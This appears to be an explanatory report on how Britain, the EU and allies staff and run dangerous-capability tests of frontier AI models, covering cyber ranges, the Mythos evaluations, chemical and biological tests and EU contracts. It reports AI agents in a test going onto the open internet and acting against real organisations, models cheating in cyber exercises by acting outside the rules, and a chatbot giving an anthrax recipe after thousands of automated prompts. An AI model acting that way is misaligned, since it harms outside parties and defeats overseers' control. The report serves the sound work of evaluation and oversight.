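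Senior staff also connect the institute to the intelligence agencies. Its interim director in 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their networks. When the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, it said the institute would build on the NCSC's expertise and work with the wider national security community, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. The institute and the NCSC have since worked together on how companies should handle reports of flaws in AI safeguards and on how defenders can use AI.

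Much less is public about the role of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), whose Porton Down site has worked on chemical weapons since 1916. UK AISI names Dstl as a partner, and the biology advertisement lists experience of working in or with Dstl as an advantage. It isn't clear from either whether Dstl's scientists write test questions, mark answers or only give occasional advice. The advertisement mentions secondments (temporary loans of staff from one organisation to another) but not which employers lend staff to the institute.

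### Chemical and biological tests

The chemical and biological team includes virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts and engineers. One of its jobs is to find out whether something that looks promising on a computer, such as a protein designed by a model, would work in a laboratory. The advertisement says the team does this using published experiments, expert review and, where appropriate, outside laboratories.

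The New York Times article describes how four of the institute's AI experts tried to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first, but after they used software to send it thousands of prompts, it produced a list of materials and a recipe. People who know how to attack a model's safeguards could do all of that. The article doesn't report whether the recipe would have worked, and the institute needs its bacteriologists to determine that.

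Their answer would probably stay inside government. The institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Outsiders can read about its expert baselines and harmless exercises such as the petunia plan, but they can't read the weapons questions or the marking guidance, so they can't check them for mistakes. The NNSA's secret marks create the same difficulty.

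The institute publishes more about safeguards. In October 2026 it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of openly released protein models was an effective safeguard and did little damage to the models' other abilities. However, someone might be able to undo this by training the model further. Another study that month tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, a developer gains less by restricting who may download such a tool.

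### The Zero Energy range

Cyber tests are easier for outsiders to follow. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step cyber range, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results from the hardest of these ranges.

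The designers of an ordinary cyber range plant a chain of weaknesses and score a model by how far along the chain it gets. Zero Energy's designers planted no chain and tried to defend the network properly, so the model had to find something they had missed. Designing such a range takes people who know how careful companies protect themselves and how attackers get in anyway. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the American security company SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture.

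The range imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three Windows directory systems, which control who may log in to what: one for office work, one for managing the network and one for research. Administrators have to use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on each machine looks for attacks. The model starts on a computer that can reach the network but has no login for it. To succeed, it has to recover the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research machines.

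The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Zorz gives the median times and costs, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the number of runs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

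A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of a technical fault. The fastest solution took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen a model do this on its earlier ranges.

Twelve successes in twelve runs mean, by the usual 95% standard, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least 78%. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run faced the same defences and the same mistakes. One important mistake was a wrongly configured router, which let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The models still had no login and had to defeat the hardened machines. But the route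 in was partly an accident, and it remained open after a specialist company's work and a review involving the NCSC. Testing the models again with the router corrected would show how much the mistake helped them.

The range was also easier than a real target in some ways. Nobody was watching for intruders, one of Windows' stronger protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the most recent security updates. But the test may also have understated the danger, since a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. Zero Energy tested what a model can do alone, and the institute didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is known as uplift.

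The NCSC gave its view of what this meant for the country the same day, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). As KBY Technologies reports it, the NCSC warned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the NCSC's security standards. It thought defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks, and it expected openly released models to reach a similar level during 2027. It told organisations to take whatever they could off the internet and to install security updates on the rest within hours.

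Most of these judgements could not have been made from the range alone. Estimating what share of British networks is weaker than Zero Energy requires knowing what British networks look like, which the NCSC has learned from years of helping organisations that attackers have broken into. An institute without such a partner could still have reported that a model solved a range, but its government would have had to guess how serious the threat was.

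Zero Energy took five months to build, and models solved it the first time the institute used it. At the median costs, the 23 successful runs came to less than $7,000. The main expense in a cyber assessment is therefore paying the people who design the range, and a state that pays for one range should expect to need another within the year. Testers can still use a solved range to find out when cheaper or openly released models can solve it too.

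### An accident during testing

On 28 July 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had been attempting a cyber exercise, and some had gone onto the open internet and acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

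The test designers had deliberately given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, so the agents did not have to break out of the test environment to get online. The institute admits that it was too slow to reconsider this access as models became more capable. It also had no live monitoring of the exercise. The first action took place on 25 July, so up to three days passed before general security monitoring picked up the traffic.

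The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). With support from the NCSC, several of its teams had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how they design the tests, though some work remained.

A country that wants to test models for cyber risk therefore needs operational security staff as well as test designers. A designer wants the exercise to resemble a real attack. Someone else has to work out what the model could reach if it ignored the limits of the task, watch the traffic during the test and have the authority to stop it. People who defend networks ordinarily have these skills, and they are also well placed to catch a badly configured router. They are easier to find than nerve-agent chemists, but an institute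 that recruits only AI researchers and writers of hacking puzzles may overlook them.

A small institute could avoid the danger by cutting its range off from the internet. This would make the tests somewhat less realistic, because an attacker who can look things up and download tools is more capable than one who can't, but it's probably worth doing for a first range. Britain's institute needed about two months to restart most of its tests, even with more than 100 technical staff and help from the NCSC.

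### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the government announced a second body that will combine AI and biological expertise. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' share is computing, credits for using their models, access to their most capable models and technical help, so the lab can't use it to pay virologists. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, will also work with the lab.

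The lab will initially work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments, not on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. It could still affect testing, because it will recruit from the same small group of people as UK AISI, those who understand both AI and pathogens. This may make hiring harder for UK AISI at first and easier later, once the lab has trained more of them. The wider initiative to which the lab belongs includes Dstl, the UK Health Security Agency and the Animal and Plant Health Agency, so it also gives Dstl a public role alongside a civilian AI organisation.

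If the government later asked the lab's scientists to help judge OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, they would be judging companies that had supplied up to two-thirds of the lab's initial backing. UK AISI also depends on AI companies for access to models, but the government pays its staff, and its chair sold his Anthropic shares after he joined. A smaller state that accepts similar help would do well to have a separate body test the donors' models, as Britain has done so far.

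### What another state could copy

The pay arrangements would be among the easiest to copy, because a finance ministry can approve a technical allowance for a few dozen posts without reforming the whole civil service. Secondments are even cheaper, since the specialist keeps the old job, pension and clearance, but a defence laboratory has to be willing to lose someone useful for a year or two. The institute's practice of sponsoring people without clearance would also work elsewhere if the state's vetting office can process them quickly.

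Much of the testing software is free. UK AISI released Inspect, its system for running tests and marking the answers, in April 2024, and has since published tools for isolating AI agents and parts of the research software behind its tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that several other national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect. These tools save a new institute months of engineering, but they don't include the weapons questions or the judgement needed to mark the answers.

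Cyber ranges are for sale too. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios that the company will host and manage, as well as custom ones. A Swiss or Korean institute could start with one of these and ask its own network defenders to check how closely it resembles the systems they protect.

Britain's access to unreleased models is harder for other states to copy, and it is not secure. UK AISI has no legal power to demand models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it lost early access for 17 days in autumn 2026 after a request from the White House. UK AISI's reputation helps it get models, but a new institute would have to earn its own reputation.

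UK AISI could assemble its staff within a few years partly because GCHQ and Porton Down already existed and the government was willing to connect them to the institute. GCHQ traces its history to 1919, and Porton Down is older still. Over that time they have accumulated secret records, specialised laboratories and vetted staff who have trained their successors. A state that has a signals agency or a defence laboratory can make the same connection. A state that has neither can hire a former official from abroad, who will bring good judgement but no access to current intelligence.

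## Claude Mythos in 2026: governments that relied on Britain's tests

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but kept it from the public because it thought the model was dangerously good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, access went instead to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. It said Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about.

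American government agencies had access too. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, UK AISI was the only body outside the United States given the model to judge its safety. UK AISI published its results on 13 April, six days after the announcement. Other governments that wanted an independent opinion of Mythos had to rely on Britain's.

### What the institute tested

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. The first is capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. However, each task tests one skill, and a real attack involves a sequence of dozens of steps across many machines.

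The institute tested a whole attack using The Last Ones, its 32-step range, which imitates a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and tries to take it over completely. Mythos had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). It finished the attack three times and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit, so it would probably have done better with more tokens.

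Another government could have afforded the same test. Project Glasswing members paid $25 per million tokens that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote, so ten full attempts would have cost at most $125,000. The model and a suitable cyber range were harder to get.

Mythos could not finish the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which includes operational technology (the equipment that controls machinery in places such as power stations). The institute warned against reading much into this because the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test showed little about how well it could attack the machinery.

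Neither range had human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### How much three successes in ten can show

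By the usual 95% standard, three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to about 65%. This uncertainty doesn't matter much to a government that only wants to know whether to worry. If a criminal tries the model once on each of ten networks like this one, with a chance p of success on each, the chance of getting into at least one is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. That is about 50% if p is 7%, and about 97% if p is 30%.

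Ten attempts are much less useful for comparing models. In May the AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. Even if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would come out that far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. The newer version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts, and this was a clearer sign of progress. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so a foreign official who had filed the April results under that name could easily have missed the change.

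Within weeks, the scores on single tasks had also changed, and Mythos no longer had the highest. Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos so OpenAI rides to the rescue* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 71.4% on the institute's expert-level tasks and Mythos scored 68.6%. The Mythos figure may differ from April's 73% because the institute used a different set of tasks.

In July the institute reported that every model it had checked sometimes cheated in cyber tests by acting outside the rules of the exercise. A model that cheats may appear to have a skill it lacks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for Mythos Preview at 7.8% of runs, the lowest of the models it lists. The institute had not said in April whether it checked the three successful attempts for cheating, and readers abroad couldn't check them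 without the records.

### What Germany and Australia did

Soon after the announcement, POLITICO asked eight national cyber security agencies in Europe about their contact with Anthropic. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that only Germany's agency, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to the company. The talks had given the BSI some insight into how the model worked, but the agency had not been able to test it. Britain's AI minister, by contrast, said that his government had already acted on its institute's findings.

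Australia's signals agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, shows what a government can do with another country's published results. It first advised the public about models like Mythos on 9 April, before the British results came out. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) updated that advice on 30 April and relied on the British evaluation for several points:

- Mythos was the first model to link separate hacking tasks into a complete intrusion.
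- The test networks had no active defenders or alarms.
- The model kept improving as the institute gave it more computing, so attackers with more money and time would probably get further.

It also used evidence from elsewhere. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos found in a single release of its Firefox browser, and researchers had reproduced many of the model's techniques with cheap models that anyone can download.

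The Directorate told organisations to install security updates quickly, take systems off the internet where they could, build several layers of defence and rehearse their response to an attack. It said events since 9 April had confirmed its original advice. The British findings therefore gave the advice independent support but did not change it much, and it would have been sensible whether Mythos succeeded 7% or 65% of the time.

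The Directorate went further than the British results allow when it wrote that "existing defensive controls, when properly implemented, remain an effective friction" against such attacks. It cited the model's difficulty in moving between office networks and industrial equipment. But the institute had tested Mythos on networks without active defences, so its results couldn't show how well defences work, and it had specifically warned against drawing conclusions from Cooling Tower. The Directorate also said that the model had needed extra prompting from people. That detail is not in the British post, so the Directorate may have had other evidence, perhaps from its Five Eyes partners. A few weeks later, the newer version of Mythos finished Cooling Tower.

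CEPA made the opposite mistake when it described the British evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. The institute had said it couldn't be sure about well-defended systems. The original post is short and clear, but two expert readers still drew conclusions it doesn't support.

### The EU's five months of asking

The EU sought access to the model itself. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission, the EU's executive, demanding access for ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. By 11 May OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026), while Anthropic had not yet agreed to anything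 similar.

The EU had little legal leverage at this stage. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, told POLITICO that the Act would bind Anthropic once the company put the model on the European market, which it had not done. The Decoder adds that even a company's internal use of a model can sometimes count as putting it on the market. In any case, the Commission couldn't enforce the relevant rules until 2 August.

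At the end of May, Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, but the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. In June a US export order, since lifted, interrupted all foreign access to the model.

The Commission presented a plan for AI and cyber security on 7 July, before ENISA had tested Mythos. The plan, which the Council of the EU has published, cites UK AISI's results in its first footnote as evidence that the length of task a model can complete without help has been doubling within months.

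On 10 September, 156 days after Anthropic's first announcement, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). ENISA had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission has not said whether political pressure, its new legal powers or ordinary negotiation persuaded Anthropic to grant access.

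ENISA's access was limited. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. TNW notes that neither side has said which configuration ENISA is testing. If ENISA's version refuses to carry out attacks, the agency can use it to find flaws in European software but can't easily measure how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards.

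### The case for relying on Britain

Foreign governments could read the British results six days after the announcement, without paying for them or building their own institutes. If eight European agencies had each built a cyber range and rerun the 32 steps of The Last Ones, they would mostly have learned the same thing. They could probably do more good by helping hospitals and power companies install security updates.

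Other countries can benefit from British tests even if they never read the results, because fixing a model's flaws protects potential victims wherever they live. CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen flaws that could have let users get help with biological weapons, all of which were fixed before release.

CEPA concludes that London is currently the best place to have a new model independently appraised. It says Washington and Brussels both respect the institute, and it worries that companies would otherwise face many overlapping and inconsistent national tests. But it concedes that the institute can't force a company or government to act on its findings and doesn't cover every kind of risk. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that he doubted any single outside tester could set global standards.

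British findings can also help other governments prepare for models that don't exist yet. In July the AISI estimated that the best openly released models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. On that estimate, a government that read the April results could have expected a model as capable as Mythos Preview to become available for anyone to download between August and November, leaving it at least four months to prepare.

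### What a reader abroad cannot do

A government that relies on the British results can't repeat the test or put follow-up questions to the model. It may not learn of a mistake until Britain finds it. The institute, for example, published its analysis of the cheating problem three months after the Mythos results. An ally could reduce this risk by asking Britain to share the records of a few runs in confidence, including failed ones. Its own network defenders could then judge whether the model had done what the institute reported.

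The British test also may not reflect the systems other countries use. The Last Ones is an invented company network, and a country whose ministries and banks use different software might be easier or harder to attack. South Korean government offices, for example, write many of their documents in Hancom's word processor, which is rare elsewhere and unlikely to be included in a British test. Attackers often get into a network by sending an employee a convincing email, but the models in the British test started with access, so the test did not measure how well Mythos could write such an email in Korean or Swiss German.

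British findings about an American model are even less useful for assessing a model built at home. Mythos's score doesn't show whether the next model from Mistral or the makers of Apertus will be dangerous. At best, a developer could argue that its model adds little risk because it is weaker at hacking than models anyone can already download. To support that argument, the developer would have to run the same tests on its own model and the ones it is compared with, which requires at least some of the expertise it hoped to get from others.

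Other governments also cannot count on Britain to keep publishing. UK AISI keeps most of its chemical and biological findings private, so Mythos was an unusually favourable case for readers abroad. In August the AI minister defended the voluntary system through which the institute gets models to test, though he did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, so governments that had planned to read Britain's assessment before the release could not do so.

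Even an accurate and timely test result doesn't show how much harm a model will do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. Defenders may have repaired enough flaws in time, or criminals may have been slow to adopt the model. Each government needs its own network defenders to work out which explanation fits its country.

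These objections matter most when a government has to make a specific decision, such as whether a domestic developer may release a model or which power company needs help first. They matter much less when it is giving general advice, as Australia was. Britain's results were good enough for Australia's purpose because it needed to know only that the threat was real and growing.

### Learning to run the tests

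Britain has offered to teach other countries how it tests models. On 28 April its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the Mythos evaluation had attracted interest abroad and that Britain would work with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she promised to publish best practice in July. Britain agreed to share research findings with Australia's AI institute in May and issued a joint statement on AI security with Germany in June. Britain's own institute published a post on best practice on 23 July, after the International Network met in Seoul.

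Lessons in testing would help with several of the objections. An institute that knows how to design a cyber range can build one that resembles its own country's networks and test domestic models on it. It can also practise on openly released models, which it can download without permission. But the lessons wouldn't give another country access to Mythos, because Anthropic and, as the export order showed, the US government decide who gets it.

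*In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a paper on this dependence from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that middle powers can either align themselves with the United States or China, in the hope of getting access to the best models, or coordinate with one another. It favours coordination, because alignment doesn't guarantee access in a crisis. It proposes that middle powers use the existing network of AI institutes to share information about threats and support cross-border rapid-response teams. It also suggests that they negotiate with AI companies as a bloc.

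The EU's experience gives only modest support to the idea of negotiating as a group. ENISA eventually got a model that Germany's agency had been unable to test in April, but the 27 countries waited five months and received an older version. Sharing information looks more promising, since it needs no company's consent once one member has something to share. For new American models, that member has usually been Britain, so the group would lose its main source if companies stopped giving Britain their models early.

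CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues instead that the EU should be able to evaluate offensive cyber abilities in-house. It objects that ENISA spent weeks petitioning a private American company to see a threat to Europe's infrastructure. The Commission has partly accepted this argument. According to *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ENISA and the Commission's research centre will build a secure platform for testing AI in cyber security, and the Commission will pay for a separate European evaluation capacity that should be working in 2027.

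## The European Union: hiring outside specialists

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission can require a company to let it test a model, a power Britain's institute lacks. The Commission uses this power through its AI Office, but the office still has to know what to test for. In 2025 it advertised for outside specialists in weapons, cyber attacks and other dangers. By November 2026 its contractors ranged from small research groups to a consultancy with more than 410,000 employees.

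European governments have trouble keeping such specialists on staff. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft the AI Act, warned in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical experts to better-paying companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

### What the Commission bought

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, ties the work to three articles of the Act. Under Article 89, the AI Office monitors whether companies comply. Article 92 lets it evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models). Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk or restrict access to a model. Since 2 August 2026, it has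 also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission split the tender into six lots. The first covers CBRN weapons and the second covers cyber attacks. Three others cover loss of human control over AI, harmful manipulation and wider harm to society, and the sixth pays for software to test AI agents. In each of the first five, the contractors provide much the same services:

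- workshops with the AI Office to write threat models, scenarios and thresholds
- new test tools that are private to the Commission
- existing public tests, fitted to the threat models
- a standard procedure and report template for assessing risk
- red-teaming, uplift studies and other complex tests on request
- regular briefings on new models, safeguards and incidents.

The template should make test results from different developers easier to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological tests. If one company compares its model with rested experts and another uses hurried novices, the AI Office can't tell which model is more dangerous.

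Keeping the new tools private stops developers from training their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. The tools may be hard to keep private in a dispute, though, because a company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, and its lawyers will want to see the questions and marking guidance.

The Future of Life Institute gave the budget as €9.08 million in spring 2025. The notice published that July estimated €9.33 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing on the Romanian tender website licitatia.ro. Either way, the six lots average about €1.5 million each. The CBRN work lasts three years. If the other lots do too, each would get about €500,000 a year on average, and all six together about €3 million a year, whereas UK AISI has £66 million.

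That money can pay for workshops and question sets, but not for many large uplift studies. Gupta and colleagues needed 67 specialists to mark the plans in their CBRN study. If each specialist earned €1,000 a day for five days, marking alone would cost €335,000, about two-thirds of an average lot's annual budget. The Commission would also have to pay the people writing the plans, and that study had 527 of them.

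### Who won the contracts

FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety group from California, leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists two partners: SecureBio, the American biosecurity group that tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI, and SaferAI, a French group that specialises in risk modelling. The consortium also has three subcontractors. GovAI, a British research centre, works on threat models, Nemesys Insights on CBRN threats, and Equistamp on test engineering.

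SecureBio (2026) says its share of the work is to adapt its existing biological tests to the Commission's framework, write new ones to fill gaps, measure how well human experts do, and build software that makes the tests easier to run consistently.

The consortium looks strongest in biology, where SecureBio is a full partner. The only member FAR.AI lists for chemical, radiological and nuclear threats is a subcontractor that also covers biological threats.

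The cyber lot went to a consortium led by the French consultancy Capgemini, which announced its role on 5 November (Capgemini, 2026). It is working with Wavestone, another French consultancy, and the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's national measurement and testing laboratory. They will model new cyber threats, develop tests and assess models when the AI Office asks. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* that the programme also aims to standardise how testers measure a model's ability to attack networks and find flaws in software.

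All three members of the cyber consortium are French, while the CBRN consortium has an American leader. This fits the European market, which has many companies that test network security but few that assess whether a chatbot could help make a pathogen.

Capgemini's announcement came nine months after FAR.AI's and three months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. By then the AI Office already had a cyber case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Lawyers can answer one of the questions, whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, but the office also needs cyber specialists to work out what the agents did and whether better precautions would have stopped them.

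### Secret material and the Commission's own scientists

Neither the tender notice nor the CBRN and cyber contractors' announcements mention security clearances or classified information. The Commission can keep a tool private through an ordinary confidentiality clause, without classifying it. Classified work is harder to contract out because, for most levels of EU classified information, a contractor needs a facility clearance from its own government. Getting one takes time, even for a company with cleared staff.

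Even with security clearances, the contractors would have little classified information to work with, because the EU has no nuclear weapons laboratory or signals intelligence agency of its own. Only member states have these, and Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets them withhold information if they think disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. The AI Office would therefore have to persuade a member state such as France or Germany to help, much as a civilian institute has to persuade its own country's defence ministry.

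The Commission has its own scientists at the Joint Research Centre, but neither consortium includes them. The centre's laboratories in Germany and Belgium handle nuclear materials, and its staff help police forces trace smuggled material to its source. The staff could judge a smuggling scenario, such as the one in Gupta and colleagues' study, without knowing how to design a weapon.

According to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the secure platform that the centre is to build with ENISA will let organisations find out how well AI helps them defend their networks. The Commission does not intend the platform for checking whether models comply with the AI Act.

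FAR.AI's contract should run until early 2029. The announcements from FAR.AI and SecureBio describe plans but give no dates for individual results. Because the new tools are private, outsiders may never see much of what the contractors deliver and will have to judge the work mainly by what the AI Office does with it.

The office needs its own experts to notice if a contractor's work is poor. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) was recruiting four kinds of specialist to strengthen the office's supervision and enforcement. The office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert it to systemic risks. ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), two of whose researchers joined the panel, mentions cyber offence and misuse in general among the members' subjects, but not biology or chemistry.

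### What the Virology Capabilities Test found without secret data

SecureBio is adapting its own Virology Capabilities Test, among others, for the Commission. The test shows how much specialists can learn about a model without classified information.

The test has 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories, many of which people normally learn to solve through hands-on lab work. Virologists with doctorates wrote the questions and other experts reviewed them. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, shows a picture and offers several statements about the cause or the remedy. A person or model gets the question right only by picking all the true statements and none of the false ones.

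The 2025 paper that introduced the test reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, then the best model tested, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

The experts scored low partly because of the marking. Suppose every question has five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. A model that was right 85% of the time would score 0.85⁵, or about 44%. A modest lead on each statement can therefore double the final score. The real questions vary in length, and mistakes within a question are probably related, so these figures are only illustrative. But they suggest that o3 was somewhat better than the virologists at this kind of problem, not twice as knowledgeable.

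Even so, the result mattered, because a developer could no longer say that its model knew only what was in textbooks and would be little use when an experiment failed. Virologists wrote the test from their ordinary professional knowledge, and the model did well. Any country with a few good virology departments could have written a similar one.

Leading models now often beat experts on such tests, so the AI Office will learn little from another high score. It can still use the older questions to check whether a small or openly released model has caught up, but it will learn more about the leading models from SecureBio's new tests and from uplift studies.

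### DualChem: government advice on a private test

Experts from CAISI and elsewhere in the US government advised Scale AI, a private company that sells training data and tests to AI developers, on the scope of a chemistry test and the types of question to include. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes the test as a set of 600 questions about laboratory work, such as designing, making and purifying molecules, that either an honest researcher or someone planning harm might ask. Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level expertise checked them.

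Scale tested more than 30 models. They averaged about 50%, and the best scored about 67%. In a separate comparison, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one.

A model's help raised people's scores by half, but they still did much worse than the best models do alone. These people may have had a weaker model, or they may have rejected good advice because they couldn't recognise it. If they rejected good advice, the danger would grow as users learned to trust the model, even if the model did not improve. The AI Office should therefore also ask how the model scores without a person whenever a contractor reports an uplift study.

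DualChem also found that the models often identified a question as one that might be dangerous and answered it anyway. Their ratings of how dangerous each question was agreed only weakly with the experts'. A developer therefore can't show that its model is safe just by showing that it can identify risky requests.

The US government's role is worth copying. A government chemist who knows the steps at which real weapon-makers have failed can tell a private company to write more questions about those steps without explaining why. The company's chemists can then write the questions and mark the answers using open knowledge. An outsider might guess the reason from the number of questions on each subject, which is an argument for publishing only part of the test.

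But the subjects Sehwag lists are all laboratory chemistry. They don't include turning a chemical into a weapon or spreading it, where most of the secret knowledge lies. A model with a high score may be able to help someone make a dangerous substance, but the test doesn't measure whether the model could help them use it.

### Whether testers need secret data

Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson think tests without classified data leave a dangerous gap. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) criticises companies and governments for concentrating on one threat, a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus. They say this neglects states and organised groups, as well as chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread from person to person.

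Their first argument is that making a nerve agent involves different steps from making a virus, so a model needs a separate test for each. This is right, but it doesn't show that the tests need secret data. DualChem, which appeared eight months after their article, covers a good deal of chemistry with questions written by people without security clearances. Gupta and colleagues likewise ran uplift tests in all four CBRN domains.

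Their second argument is that companies and their advisers lack access to the intelligence that would show what states and terrorist groups are likely to attempt. This is a better reason for using secret data. In an invented example, a test covers four ways of carrying out a chemical attack. A model scores 80% on one and 27% on each of the other three, for an average of about 40%. This is below the testers' 50% threshold for concern. But if an intelligence service knows that the groups it watches are interested only in the first method, the relevant score is 80%.

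In this example, the secret information changes the conclusion but not the test questions. The contractor needs no security clearance as long as it reports the four scores separately, because an official with clearance can weight them afterwards. The Commission could ask for results in this form now and share them with any member state whose intelligence service is willing to review them.

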